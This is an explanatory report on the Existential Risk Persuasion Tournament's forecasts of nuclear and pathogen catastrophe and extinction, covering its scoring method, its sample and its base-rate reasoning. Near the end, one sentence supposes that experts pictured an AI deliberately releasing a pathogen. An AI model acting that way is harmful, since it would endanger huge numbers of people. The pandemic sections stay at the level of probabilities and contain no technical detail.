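# Forecasts of nuclear, biological, climate and natural risks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

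## What did the tournament ask, and who answered?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest about threats to human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make forecasts and how to improve them, ran it from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Most of the experts specialized in artificial intelligence, biological threats, nuclear weapons or climate. The superforecasters had a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants estimated how likely various dangers were to kill a tenth of humanity, or nearly everyone, by 2030, 2050 and 2100, then spent months trying to change each other's minds.

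Before the XPT, the best-known numbers of this kind were the personal estimates that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published in *The Precipice* (2020). He gave a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the following century, about 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the rest of the literature consisted of scattered op-eds, blog posts and think-tank reports, plus a conference survey that people had filled in hurriedly. Nobody could compare the figures because the definitions varied so much that "AI risk" might mean anything from annoyance to human extinction. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments had identified the superforecasters, applied for a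 grant in 2021, and the team spent about six months on definitions alone.

### Stages and rewards

Forecasters first gave probabilities without seeing anyone else's. In the second stage, superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from every field, and both groups could revise their forecasts. FRI then merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to engage with each other. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Forecasters explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in all. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction, and each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

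FRI set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accurate forecasts on questions that would be resolved by then. It also gave cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Forecasters can't wait until 2100 to be paid, so for the long-run questions FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards them for predicting other forecasters' answers.

In an invented example, a forecaster thinks a disaster has a 1% chance of happening by 2100, and predicts that the median answer will be 2% among superforecasters and 7% among experts. The actual medians are 3% and 10%. The predictions are off by 1 and 3 percentage points, so if the penalty is the sum of the squared errors, it is 1 + 9 = 10. A second forecaster thinks the chance is 15%, assumes everyone else does too, and predicts 15% for both groups. Those predictions are off by 12 and 5 points, for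 a penalty of 144 + 25 = 169. Neither forecaster's own estimate of the risk enters the calculation.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that this method should draw out honest thinking about the disaster itself, because if the people on the other side are able and are studying the question in earnest, a forecaster's best guess at their answer is his or her own best guess at the truth. The argument works only if everyone expects everyone else to behave that way. Forecasters could also score well by colluding or by sharing a lazy habit such as always writing 50%, so the organisers need rules that make those strategies impractical or unattractive.

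There is some evidence for the method. Karger described an experiment with 1,500 members of the public on short-run questions. A third had no reward for accuracy, a third earned money for being close to the real outcome, and a third earned money for being close to superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. This is encouraging for questions that resolve soon, but it can't tell us much about 2100. In the XPT, each forecaster also had to predict the answers of two groups, which often differed several-fold, and nobody can match both just by thinking hard about the truth. The scores must therefore partly measure familiarity with how each group thinks.

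The long-run figures that FRI mainly reports, and that people usually quote from the XPT, are the forecasters' own beliefs, and no payment depended directly on them.

### What counted as a catastrophe

In the XPT, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. With about eight billion people alive, that means over 800 million deaths, more than ten times the toll of the Second World War. A disaster that killed a billion people evenly over thirty years would not count. Extinction is a fall in the human population to below 5,000, so ten thousand survivors in one isolated region would rule it out.

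Participants gave probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, natural pathogens, non-anthropogenic risks (causes outside human control, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes) and all causes together. FRI's funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so FRI asked for the probability of a pathogen catastrophe only once, in a survey after the tournament, and those forecasts did not go through the months of debate. The tournament did not ask for the probability of catastrophe or extinction from climate change, although nine climate experts took part. Participants who feared warming could account for it only in their forecasts for all causes together.

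FRI reports each group's median, which is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. When most probabilities are small, one high answer can greatly raise the mean. If nine people answer 0.1% and one answers 30%, the mean is about 3.1%, but the median is still 0.1%. The median is also barely affected by careless entries, and there were some. One participant recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. However, a median doesn't show whether a minority is much more worried than the rest. FRI's confidence intervals don't show this either, because they describe uncertainty about where the group's median lies and leave out how unsure each forecaster felt.

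### The totals, and the failure to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Dividing the medians gives a rough estimate of the share of catastrophes each group expected to end in extinction, which is nearly a third for the experts and about one in nine for the superforecasters. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what would happen after a catastrophe had killed the first billion people. AI was the largest single source of extinction risk for both groups, at 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

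Karger acknowledges that nobody knows how to elicit very small probabilities well. In a separate survey of the public, answers changed by orders of magnitude when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed how it posed the question. According to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did about equally well on 38 short-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so we can't yet tell from their accuracy which group to trust.

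Few participants changed their minds during four months of debate. The clearest change was in the forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100, which experts lowered from 6% to 3% and superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.38%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' forecast was still about eight times higher. Karger gives even this change little weight, partly because the experts may have been reacting to the news rather than to the superforecasters' arguments.

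Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the stalemate in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the tournament's paper in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. The stalemate would be less puzzling if participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, and did so more freely the longer it would be before they could be proved wrong, than if they were revising their probabilities in proportion to the strength of the evidence, as ideal Bayesian reasoners do. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

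That explanation fits, but others do too. Forecasters were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and people find it hard to back down from a public position. The authors concede that this choice "may have been a mistake", according to *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the journal article with the earlier working paper. Several participants blamed the slow written comment threads. Karger cites a later FRI project on AI as evidence against the idea that more or better discussion would have closed the gap. In that project, 22 people each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments, but hardly changed their views.

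Participants who gave high probabilities for risks from AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Karger interprets this as a general belief about how fragile the world is, but acknowledges that the data can't distinguish such a belief from temperament. Some participants may also have expected AI to make the other dangers worse. Whichever explanation is right, the gaps between experts and superforecasters on nuclear weapons and on pathogens are not independent findings, because a single difference in outlook could produce both.

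The other pattern is that the forecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This does not establish that the lower probabilities are more accurate. Superforecasters did better than experts at this task because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other, but they were no better at predicting experts. Someone with an unusually high estimate who assumes that others share it will also score badly, like the second forecaster in the example above, whether or not the estimate is right.

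### Who the experts were, and how hard people tried

FRI wrote to research organisations, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. More than 500 people applied, and analysts screened them by publications and work history. FRI chose 32 experts on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 generalists who study existential risk, for a total of 80. The "domain expert" figures for nuclear weapons in the next sections are therefore based on about a dozen people.

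Karger calls this "a convenience sample" and accepts as fair the criticism that it was young and close to effective altruism, a movement that has long prioritized existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. That probably raised the experts' estimates, at least on AI. But the most alarmed experts may have been too busy working on the problem to enter, which would have lowered the experts' estimates. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, which would leave the remaining superforecasters slightly more worried than their peers. Karger is reassured that the experts' figures resemble those in earlier surveys, but those surveys may well have attracted the same sort of volunteer.

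Of the 169 people who started, 111 finished (72 superforecasters and 39 experts). About a fifth of the superforecasters and half of the experts dropped out. These counts make sense only if 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started; the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the two numbers. Some who stayed put in little effort. One participant, commenting under the institute's announcement, described spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic question, waiting more than a week for feedback, and working with a dozen mostly anonymous users whose notes looked hastily written. Another said only about a third of their team joined the discussion.

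Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, agrees that the quality varied, and compared some of them to "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". The defence is that the same complaint applies to any survey of busy people, and that the XPT engaged experts more than earlier studies of these topics did. Karger concedes that the dropouts are a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but not for the final numbers. The reasons given are that those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts, which was observed, and that those who left mostly wouldn't have changed theirs much either, which is a guess.

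Outside reviewers raised the same points. The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* in the summer of 2024. According to *Deep Analysis*, the evaluators questioned the choice of experts, the lack of training in judging rare events and the statistical treatment of uncertainty, and asked whether showing participants earlier forecasts had anchored their answers. The authors gave no written reply, and the journal article has no formal analysis of the dropouts. Karger, whose regrets overlap with these criticisms, would want fewer questions next time, more structured debate, and experts drawn from a defined population.

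### Ord's question and the XPT's

Ord's table in *The Precipice*, the natural comparison for these forecasts, estimates the risk of existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That includes extinction, but also a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. His estimates cover the hundred years to about 2120, whereas the XPT's forecasts stop at 2100.

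The difference in dates matters little. If a risk is the same every year, the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 carry roughly 78% of a century's risk, so Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war shrinks only to about 0.08%. The broader outcome could matter much more, depending on how likely one thinks permanent collapse is compared with extinction, and the XPT had no question about permanent collapse. Because of both differences, a person with consistent views should give a higher number to Ord's question than to the XPT's question on extinction. An XPT extinction forecast above Ord's figure therefore almost certainly reflects disagreement, but one below it may not. The XPT's catastrophe forecasts don't measure Ord's broader outcome either, because humanity could lose a tenth of its people and recover.

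The participants also knew Ord's numbers. FRI's background material for the AI questions listed earlier forecasts, including Ord's. Karger remembers experts who based their answers on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was "one random philosopher's beliefs". An XPT forecast close to Ord's may therefore be partly based on his.

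## How likely did they think a nuclear catastrophe was, and why did they disagree?

The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the median domain expert gave 8%. For extinction, the medians were 0.074% and 0.55%. Participants had to consider use by terrorists as well as by states, and deaths in a famine that followed a nuclear war counted along with deaths from the explosions. FRI did not ask about weapons tests, dirty bombs, power-plant accidents or accidental detonations. The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians from the last stage of the tournament, together with answers from a separate survey of the public:

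| Group | Number | Catastrophe by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Domain experts | 13 | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Experts on other risks | 45 | 1.4% | 4% | 8% | 0.01% | 0.071% | 0.19% |
| Generalists | 15 | 1% | 3.08% | 7.24% | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.7% |
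| Public | 478 | 4% | 6% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

One expert on other risks and one generalist skipped the extinction question. The public put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 1%, a thousand times the superforecasters' figure. The gap probably reflects how people handle tiny fractions more than a considered view of nuclear war.

### Most of the gap is about extinction

Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast, as with the totals for all causes, gives the share of nuclear catastrophes that the group expected to end in extinction. This share is about 1.9% for superforecasters (0.074% divided by 4%) and about 6.9% for domain experts (0.55% divided by 8%). The domain experts' extinction forecast was 7.4 times as high as the superforecasters' because they thought a catastrophe was twice as likely to happen and, if it did, 3.7 times as likely to end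 in extinction.

Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast is only a rough guide to how likely forecasters thought a catastrophe was to cause extinction, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 4% and 10%, and the chance that it leads to extinction at 50%, 1% and 1%. Their extinction forecasts are then 1%, 0.04% and 0.1%. Dividing the median of 0.1% by the median of 4% gives 2.5%, although two of the three forecasters put the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction at 1%.

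The other groups' answers suggest that the pattern is real, though. Experts on other risks, like the nuclear specialists, put the chance of a catastrophe at 8%, but their extinction forecast implies only a 2.4% chance that a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. The same calculation gives 9.7% for the generalists, about four times as high, even though the two groups thought a catastrophe about equally likely.

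Oddly, the forecasts of extinction increased much more for later dates than the forecasts of catastrophe did. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) converts the median catastrophe forecasts into yearly rates. For every date, the domain experts' rate is 0.11% or 0.12%, and the superforecasters' is between 0.05% and 0.06%. But the superforecasters' extinction forecast for 2100 is 7.4 times their forecast for 2050, although the period is less than three times as long. They may have expected later wars to be deadlier, with larger arsenals or new weapons, or they may have written down very small numbers without checking that they were consistent. The second explanation would fit Karger's warning that nobody elicits such numbers well.

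### Base rates and near misses

Forecasters disagreed about which base rate to start from. The most common answer was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether the two bombings count separately. Some excluded the Second World War as an exception, which also gave zero. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

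Some of those who started from zero used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut. If something has not happened in *n* tries, one can be about 95% confident that its chance per try is below 3/*n*. For 77 years without a catastrophe, the upper limit is 3/77, or 3.9% a year. That limit is very loose, since a risk that high would make a catastrophe by 2100 almost certain. The single 77-year record also can't show which group was right, because the chance of getting through those years without a catastrophe is about 92% at the domain experts' rate and about 96% at the superforecasters' rate.

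Counting hostile uses gives a more informative starting point, but forecasters must then guess how often a use would escalate. One use in 77 years is a rate of 1.3% a year. At that rate, the domain experts' forecast of 0.11% a year implies that about one use in 12 would lead to more than 800 million deaths, and the superforecasters' forecast implies about one in 24.

Because there were few past events to count, some forecasters also estimated the risk from near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. They listed the incidents and estimated each one's chance of ending in war. The result depends almost entirely on these estimates. With ten incidents, a 1% chance each gives about a 10% chance of at least one war, and a 10% chance each gives 65%. Forecasters also pointed out that some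 incidents may still be secret. One team wrote that such adjustments are "going to end up being very subjective". Participants with higher forecasts tended to give more weight to the Cold War incidents and to the failings of the leaders involved.

The tournament opened four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the scenario participants mentioned most was Russia using a nuclear weapon after a defeat there or a threat to Vladimir Putin's rule. Some thought the war and tension between the United States and China made the period up to the end of 2024 unusually dangerous. Others called this recency bias and spread the risk evenly over time. The steady yearly rates for catastrophe look more like the second view. The forecasts of a single weapon killing more than 1,000 people slightly reflect the first, since the superforecasters' medians imply a risk of about 0.6% a year until the end of 2024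 and 0.4% a year from then to 2030.

### Nuclear winter and the survivors

Many participants argued that killing 10% of humanity would be hard, requiring either many weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter. Some ruled out terrorism as a cause because no terrorist group could plausibly get hundreds of warheads. Extinction is harder still. A war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody has much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. Anyone forecasting extinction has to explain how fewer than 5,000 people would survive across all such places.

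The main candidate explanation is nuclear winter, the hypothesis that smoke from burning cities would cool the whole planet. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, sets out the steps. The heat and blast of a detonation start fires. Where there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, and the rising column of hot air carries soot upward. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, where air mixes very little vertically, can stay for years and block sunlight. Land then cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, rainfall patterns change within about two weeks, and crops fail. How many people starve depends on trade and on how governments and populations behave.

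Each step adds uncertainty, which the National Academies committee judged to be relatively large for the fires and their emissions and for the human response. Nobody knows well how much flammable material a modern city contains, or how rubble burns compared with standing buildings. The committee also criticized the inputs of earlier work. Many studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than now exist, and some assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee proposed that future studies use wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, and a single detonation. But it did no modelling and did not estimate deaths, so its report gives forecasters no probability to use.

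Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers largely agree that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the climate substantially, but disagree about whether that much soot would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that severe cooling is likely, while scientists at the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons have generally doubted it. Some XPT participants had noticed that much of the research on nuclear winter comes from people who campaign for arms control, though they couldn't tell whether the campaigning had led to the frightening models or the models had led to the campaigning. Ross, who sympathizes with the university scientists, replies in effect that the weapons laboratories have interests too. Both points are fair, but they don't help determine how high the soot would rise.

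A recent review, *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, favours the view that cooling would be severe, while acknowledging the dispute. In the modelling it draws on, temperatures fall in both hemispheres, starting within weeks and reaching their lowest point two to three years after the war. If that is right, the Southern Hemisphere would be a less safe refuge than some participants assumed. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

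The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the large gap on extinction may mean that experts and superforecasters disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. That is plausible, but it can't fully explain the pattern, because nuclear winter is also one of the two main routes to a catastrophe, and disagreement about it should have widened the gap between the catastrophe forecasts too. Two people could also accept the same bleak climate model and still disagree about whether fishing villages in New Zealand would survive. The teams' patchy written notes don't show how much of the disagreement was about climate and how much was about survival.

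### Shorter-run forecasts

Participants also answered questions about the next few years. The table gives the medians, with the number of people who answered in brackets.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people by 2024 | 1.5% (37) | 2% (4) | Did not happen |
| The same by 2030 | 4% (37) | 4.5% (4) | Open |
| Warheads worldwide in 2024 | 12,700 (31) | 9,949 (1) | 12,241 in January 2025 |
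| Warheads worldwide in 2030 | 12,900 (31) | 10,390 (1) | 12,187 in January 2026 |
| Nuclear-armed states in 2024 | 9 (36) | 9 (3) | 9 |
| Nuclear-armed states in 2030 | 10 (36) | 10 (3) | 9 in January 2026 |

The warhead count for January 2025 comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *SIPRI Yearbook 2025*. The superforecasters' forecast was about 460 warheads too high, an error of under 4%. The ten experts on other risks forecast 12,160, which was almost exactly right. The only domain expert forecast 9,949, far below the total but close to the 9,614 warheads in military stockpiles, so he or she may have left out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

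*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the total number of warheads had fallen to 12,187 by January 2026, while the number available for use had risen by about 130, to 9,745. Russia's usable stockpile grew from 4,309 to 4,400 and China's from 600 to 620, but the total fell because the number of retired warheads worldwide dropped from 2,627 to 2,442 (SIPRI, 2026). If both trends held until the end of 2030, the total would be about 11,900, roughly a thousand below the superforecasters' median. Their forecast of the total would then be too high, but they would still be right that countries were building up their arsenals.

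The answers to these questions don't provide enough evidence for the Forecasting Research Institute's conclusion that superforecasters expected more proliferation and less conflict than experts did. The two groups' median forecasts of the number of nuclear-armed states were the same for 2030 and differed by one for 2050. Their forecasts of nuclear use were half a percentage point apart, and only four domain experts answered that question. Only one domain expert answered the question on warheads. The institute does warn that the samples were small.

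Every group thought Russia was the most likely country to strike first against a nuclear power or its ally by 2030, with 33 superforecasters putting the chance at 1% and the four or five domain experts at 1.87%. Superforecasters put North Korea next at 0.35%, then India and Pakistan at 0.2% each. Domain experts gave 0.9% for India, 0.89% for North Korea and 0.6% for Pakistan. Superforecasters gave a 97.3% chance that nobody would carry out such a strike, and domain experts gave 93.4%. The domain experts therefore thought this kind of strike more likely than a nuclear weapon killing over 1,000 people by the same date. The two forecasts could be consistent, since a strike at sea might kill few people, but so few experts answered that the difference may not mean anything.

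No nuclear weapon had killed 1,000 people by the end of 2024, as every group expected, so the outcome barely favours a forecast of 1.5% over one of 2%. Across the 38 XPT questions that have resolved, individual participants failed to beat a rule that always predicts no change, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* One reason is that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

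### Earlier and later estimates

The XPT's extinction medians fall within the range of earlier estimates, but the highest of those estimates is more than 300 times the lowest. In 2015, Pamlin and Armstrong gave 0.005% for a nuclear war that ends human life or leaves civilisation in permanent collapse by 2115. Ord gave 0.1%. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 conference survey gave 1% for extinction by 2100. In 2021, Aird extrapolated 1.58% as the nuclear contribution to total existential risk by 2100.

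The domain experts' 0.55% is more than five times Ord's figure, even though it covers a narrower outcome and a shorter period, so they disagreed with him. Ord's stated reason for not going higher was that, with current arsenals, there is no known scientific pathway from all-out war to extinction. The domain experts' medians imply about a one in fifteen chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The superforecasters' 0.074% is almost the same as Ord's estimate when his is adjusted to end in 2100, though his also covers permanent collapse. This similarity is weak evidence of agreement, because the question's background notes gave participants Ord's number, and Ord wrote that his estimates were meant "to show the right order of magnitude", a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes.

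Ord has since written in *The Precipice Revisited* that "Nuclear risk is up", though he gives no new probability. He points to the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and the loss of a donor that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace. He also expects stockpiles to grow, perhaps substantially, which would weaken his own argument about current arsenals.

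In a 2024 FRI study with many more specialists than the XPT, Williams and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster 1%, and the median member of the public 10%. The experts' median was five times the superforecasters', compared with twice for a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 in the XPT.

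The superforecasters' answer is hard to reconcile with the XPT's. The threshold of ten million deaths is about eighty times lower than the XPT's, so the probability of reaching it should be clearly higher. Yet 1% over some twenty years is about 0.05% a year, slightly less than the 0.063% a year that XPT superforecasters gave for a catastrophe by 2050. The two groups were different people answering in different years, and the 2024 group may just have been less worried. But unless nearly every war that killed 10 million people would go on to kill 800 million, at least one of the two medians is wrong, and the XPT's 4% by 2100 may well be too high.

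The 2024 experts estimated how particular events and policies would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. The median expert also thought that six policies together would halve the risk. The most popular of these was a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of nuclear-armed states. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the conflicts they were judging would start.

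Specialists have given high probabilities before. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues describe, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but that doesn't show the experts were wrong, because an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five.

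## How likely did they think a devastating pandemic was, engineered or natural?

The median biorisk expert gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. That hundredfold gap is far wider than the gaps on AI and nuclear weapons. Adding natural pathogens brings the totals to 1.01% and 0.012%. The two groups' forecasts for smaller pandemics were much closer.

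In the main tournament, participants forecast whether a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, within five years. They gave separate forecasts for engineered and natural pathogens and debated both in their teams. For safety, FRI kept the questions on catastrophe and extinction out of the debate. It included them only in surveys before and after the tournament, and asked for numbers without reasons. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 89 superforecasters and 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey, but only 73 and 7 completed the second. The table gives the median forecasts for events by 2100, and those for catastrophe and extinction come from the second survey.

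| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% | 3.62% | 8.14% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 10% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

With seven experts, the median is the fourth-highest answer, so the 1% for extinction is one person's estimate. The published catastrophe figures also conflict. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) cites the tournament's full report for expert medians of 4% for engineered pathogens and 1.5% for natural ones, while Williams gives 3% and 0.85%. The experts thought a natural catastrophe slightly less likely than superforecasters did according to Williams's figures, but more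 likely according to Clancy's. Both sources give the same figures for extinction.

Superforecasters and experts disagreed about engineered pathogens mainly over how likely a catastrophe was to end in extinction. Dividing the medians, which requires the same caution as for nuclear weapons, suggests that superforecasters expected about one in five pandemics that killed 1% of humanity to go on to kill 10%, while experts expected a little under one in three. But superforecasters thought that about one in 80 engineered catastrophes would end in extinction, and experts thought one in three would. FRI collected no reasons, so there is no record of why the experts' figure was so high.

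Before the tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from engineered pathogens was 0.1%, ten times their later answer, while the experts' median stayed at about 1%. Dropouts don't explain the fall, because Williams finds the same pattern among people who answered both surveys. The fall was proportionally much larger than the change in AI forecasts after months of debate, and it happened on a question that nobody was supposed to discuss. Debating milder pandemics may have persuaded superforecasters that extinction was harder to cause than they had thought. Or they may have had little idea which very small number to give, and given a different one each time.

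### The historical base rate

For natural pathogens, forecasters could start from history. Teams proposed base rates between 0.1% and 0.5% a year for a disease that kills over 1% of humanity within five years. They most often settled on 0.3% to 0.35%, or roughly one such event every 300 years. The rate depended on the period they chose and the epidemics they included, and many forecasters doubted the death tolls recorded for events centuries ago.

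A yearly risk of *r* gives a 1 − (1 − *r*)^78 chance of at least one event in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. That is 21% for a yearly risk of 0.3% and 24% for 0.35%, close to the 20–24% that several teams quoted. The final medians were far lower. The superforecasters' 3.62% corresponds to about 0.047% a year, or one event every 2,100 years, and the experts' 8.14% to about 0.11% a year, or one every 900 years. The superforecasters' median was therefore below the usual base rate by a factor of six or seven, and the experts' by a factor of about three. The lowest base rate that teams proposed, 0.1% a year, gives 7.5% by 2100, about twice the superforecasters' median.

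Forecasters made the cut mainly because of medicine. They cited antibiotics, vaccines, disease surveillance, better hygiene and better general health, and expected faster vaccine development to stop slower-spreading diseases in particular. One team added that many of the worst epidemics in history happened when an existing disease reached people with no immunity to it, as smallpox did in the Americas. Few populations are still isolated enough for this to happen, so a comparable death toll would now require a pathogen new to humans. This is a good reason to expect fewer terrible epidemics, but not milder ones, because nobody would be immune to the new pathogen.

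Other considerations suggested a higher risk. Climate change, denser settlement and new farmland may bring people into contact with more new pathogens, travel spreads a disease before anyone notices it, and ageing populations are more vulnerable. Williams notes that the teams often listed points on both sides without saying how they weighed them against each other, so the size of the cut is largely unexplained.

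Clancy cites an estimate by *The Economist* that Covid-19 caused about ten million excess deaths in 2021, or 0.1% of the world's population. Five years at that rate would have killed about 50 million people, short of the 80 million the XPT required. This supports lowering the base rate, but only somewhat, because Covid-19 killed a small share of the people it infected, and we can't infer from its toll how well hospitals and vaccine makers would cope with something like smallpox.

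### Accidents and weapons

There was no comparable record for engineered pathogens. Forecasters disagreed about whether to count only confirmed laboratory escapes or also suspected ones and near misses. For biological weapons, most counted only attacks deadly enough to meet the question's threshold, which usually gave a base rate of zero. The exception was attacks by states that killed at least 1,000 people, because Japan had carried out such attacks in China during the Second World War. Some teams also counted older episodes, such as the colonial use of smallpox against Indigenous peoples.

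Most teams expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to create, and several thought attackers would gain more from it than defenders. They disagreed about how hard it would be to make a pathogen that both spread widely and killed a large share of its victims, and about whether anyone would use one. Many saw little reason for a government that already had bombs to want a weapon that was expensive to develop, hard to control and had no record of success. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want one as a deterrent, that a group wishing to kill everyone wouldn't care about aiming it, and that technology might remove some of the drawbacks.

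The argument about strategic value is fairly strong for states that want to win wars. It is much weaker for accidents and for the rare group that wants mass death for its own sake. The forecast therefore depends on how many such groups there will be and how capable they become, and there is little historical evidence about either.

The experts seem to have expected the danger from engineered pathogens to peak before mid-century. They gave such a pathogen a 1.22% chance of killing over 1% of humanity by 2030 and an 8% chance by 2050, but added only about two percentage points for the next fifty years. Clancy converts these into yearly risks of 0.18% until 2030, 0.35% from then until 2050 and 0.05% afterwards. The superforecasters' yearly risk barely changes, going from 0.04% to 0.06% and then 0.05%. Clancy interprets this as weak evidence that both groups expected a "time of perils", a period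 in which new technology makes engineered pandemics more likely. The evidence is weak because the experts' yearly risk for natural pathogens also rises from 0.14% to 0.21% and then falls to 0.07%, which genetic engineering can't explain.

### Close on the pathways, far apart on the total

FRI also asked how many times certain events would happen by 2050. Investigators often can't establish whether an outbreak began in a laboratory, so if a panel of experts judged an outbreak 30% likely to have begun in one, it would count as 0.3 of an event.

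| Expected number of events by 2050 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escape kills over 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Non-state bioweapon kills over 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| State bioweapon kills over 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Non-state bioweapon kills over 100,000 | 0.038 | 0 |
| State bioweapon kills over 100,000 | 0.15 | 0 |

Experts expected more small attacks than superforecasters did, but fewer laboratory escapes and fewer large attacks. They nevertheless thought extinction was a hundred times more likely than superforecasters did.

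The superforecasters' answers are reasonably consistent. They expected about 0.19 attacks killing over 100,000 people by 2050 and gave a 1.5% chance of an engineered pathogen killing 80 million by then, so roughly one such attack in 13 would have to kill that many. The experts' answers are inconsistent, because their median forecast was zero attacks killing over 100,000, yet they gave an 8% chance of an engineered pathogen killing 80 million. Laboratory accidents could explain the difference only if about one deadly escape in six killed 80 million people.

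Williams offers two explanations. One or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of the pathways. Or the experts may have had in mind a pathway that FRI did not ask about, such as an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen, if that would not count as an attack by a non-state actor. The AI explanation would fit the wider finding that people who feared AI also feared pathogens, but it can't explain the experts' higher forecasts of natural pandemics. Another possibility is that different people answered the two sets of questions. Everyone had to forecast pathogens killing over 1% of humanity, but the pathway questions were optional, so the pathway medians could reflect a few experts who happened to be less worried.

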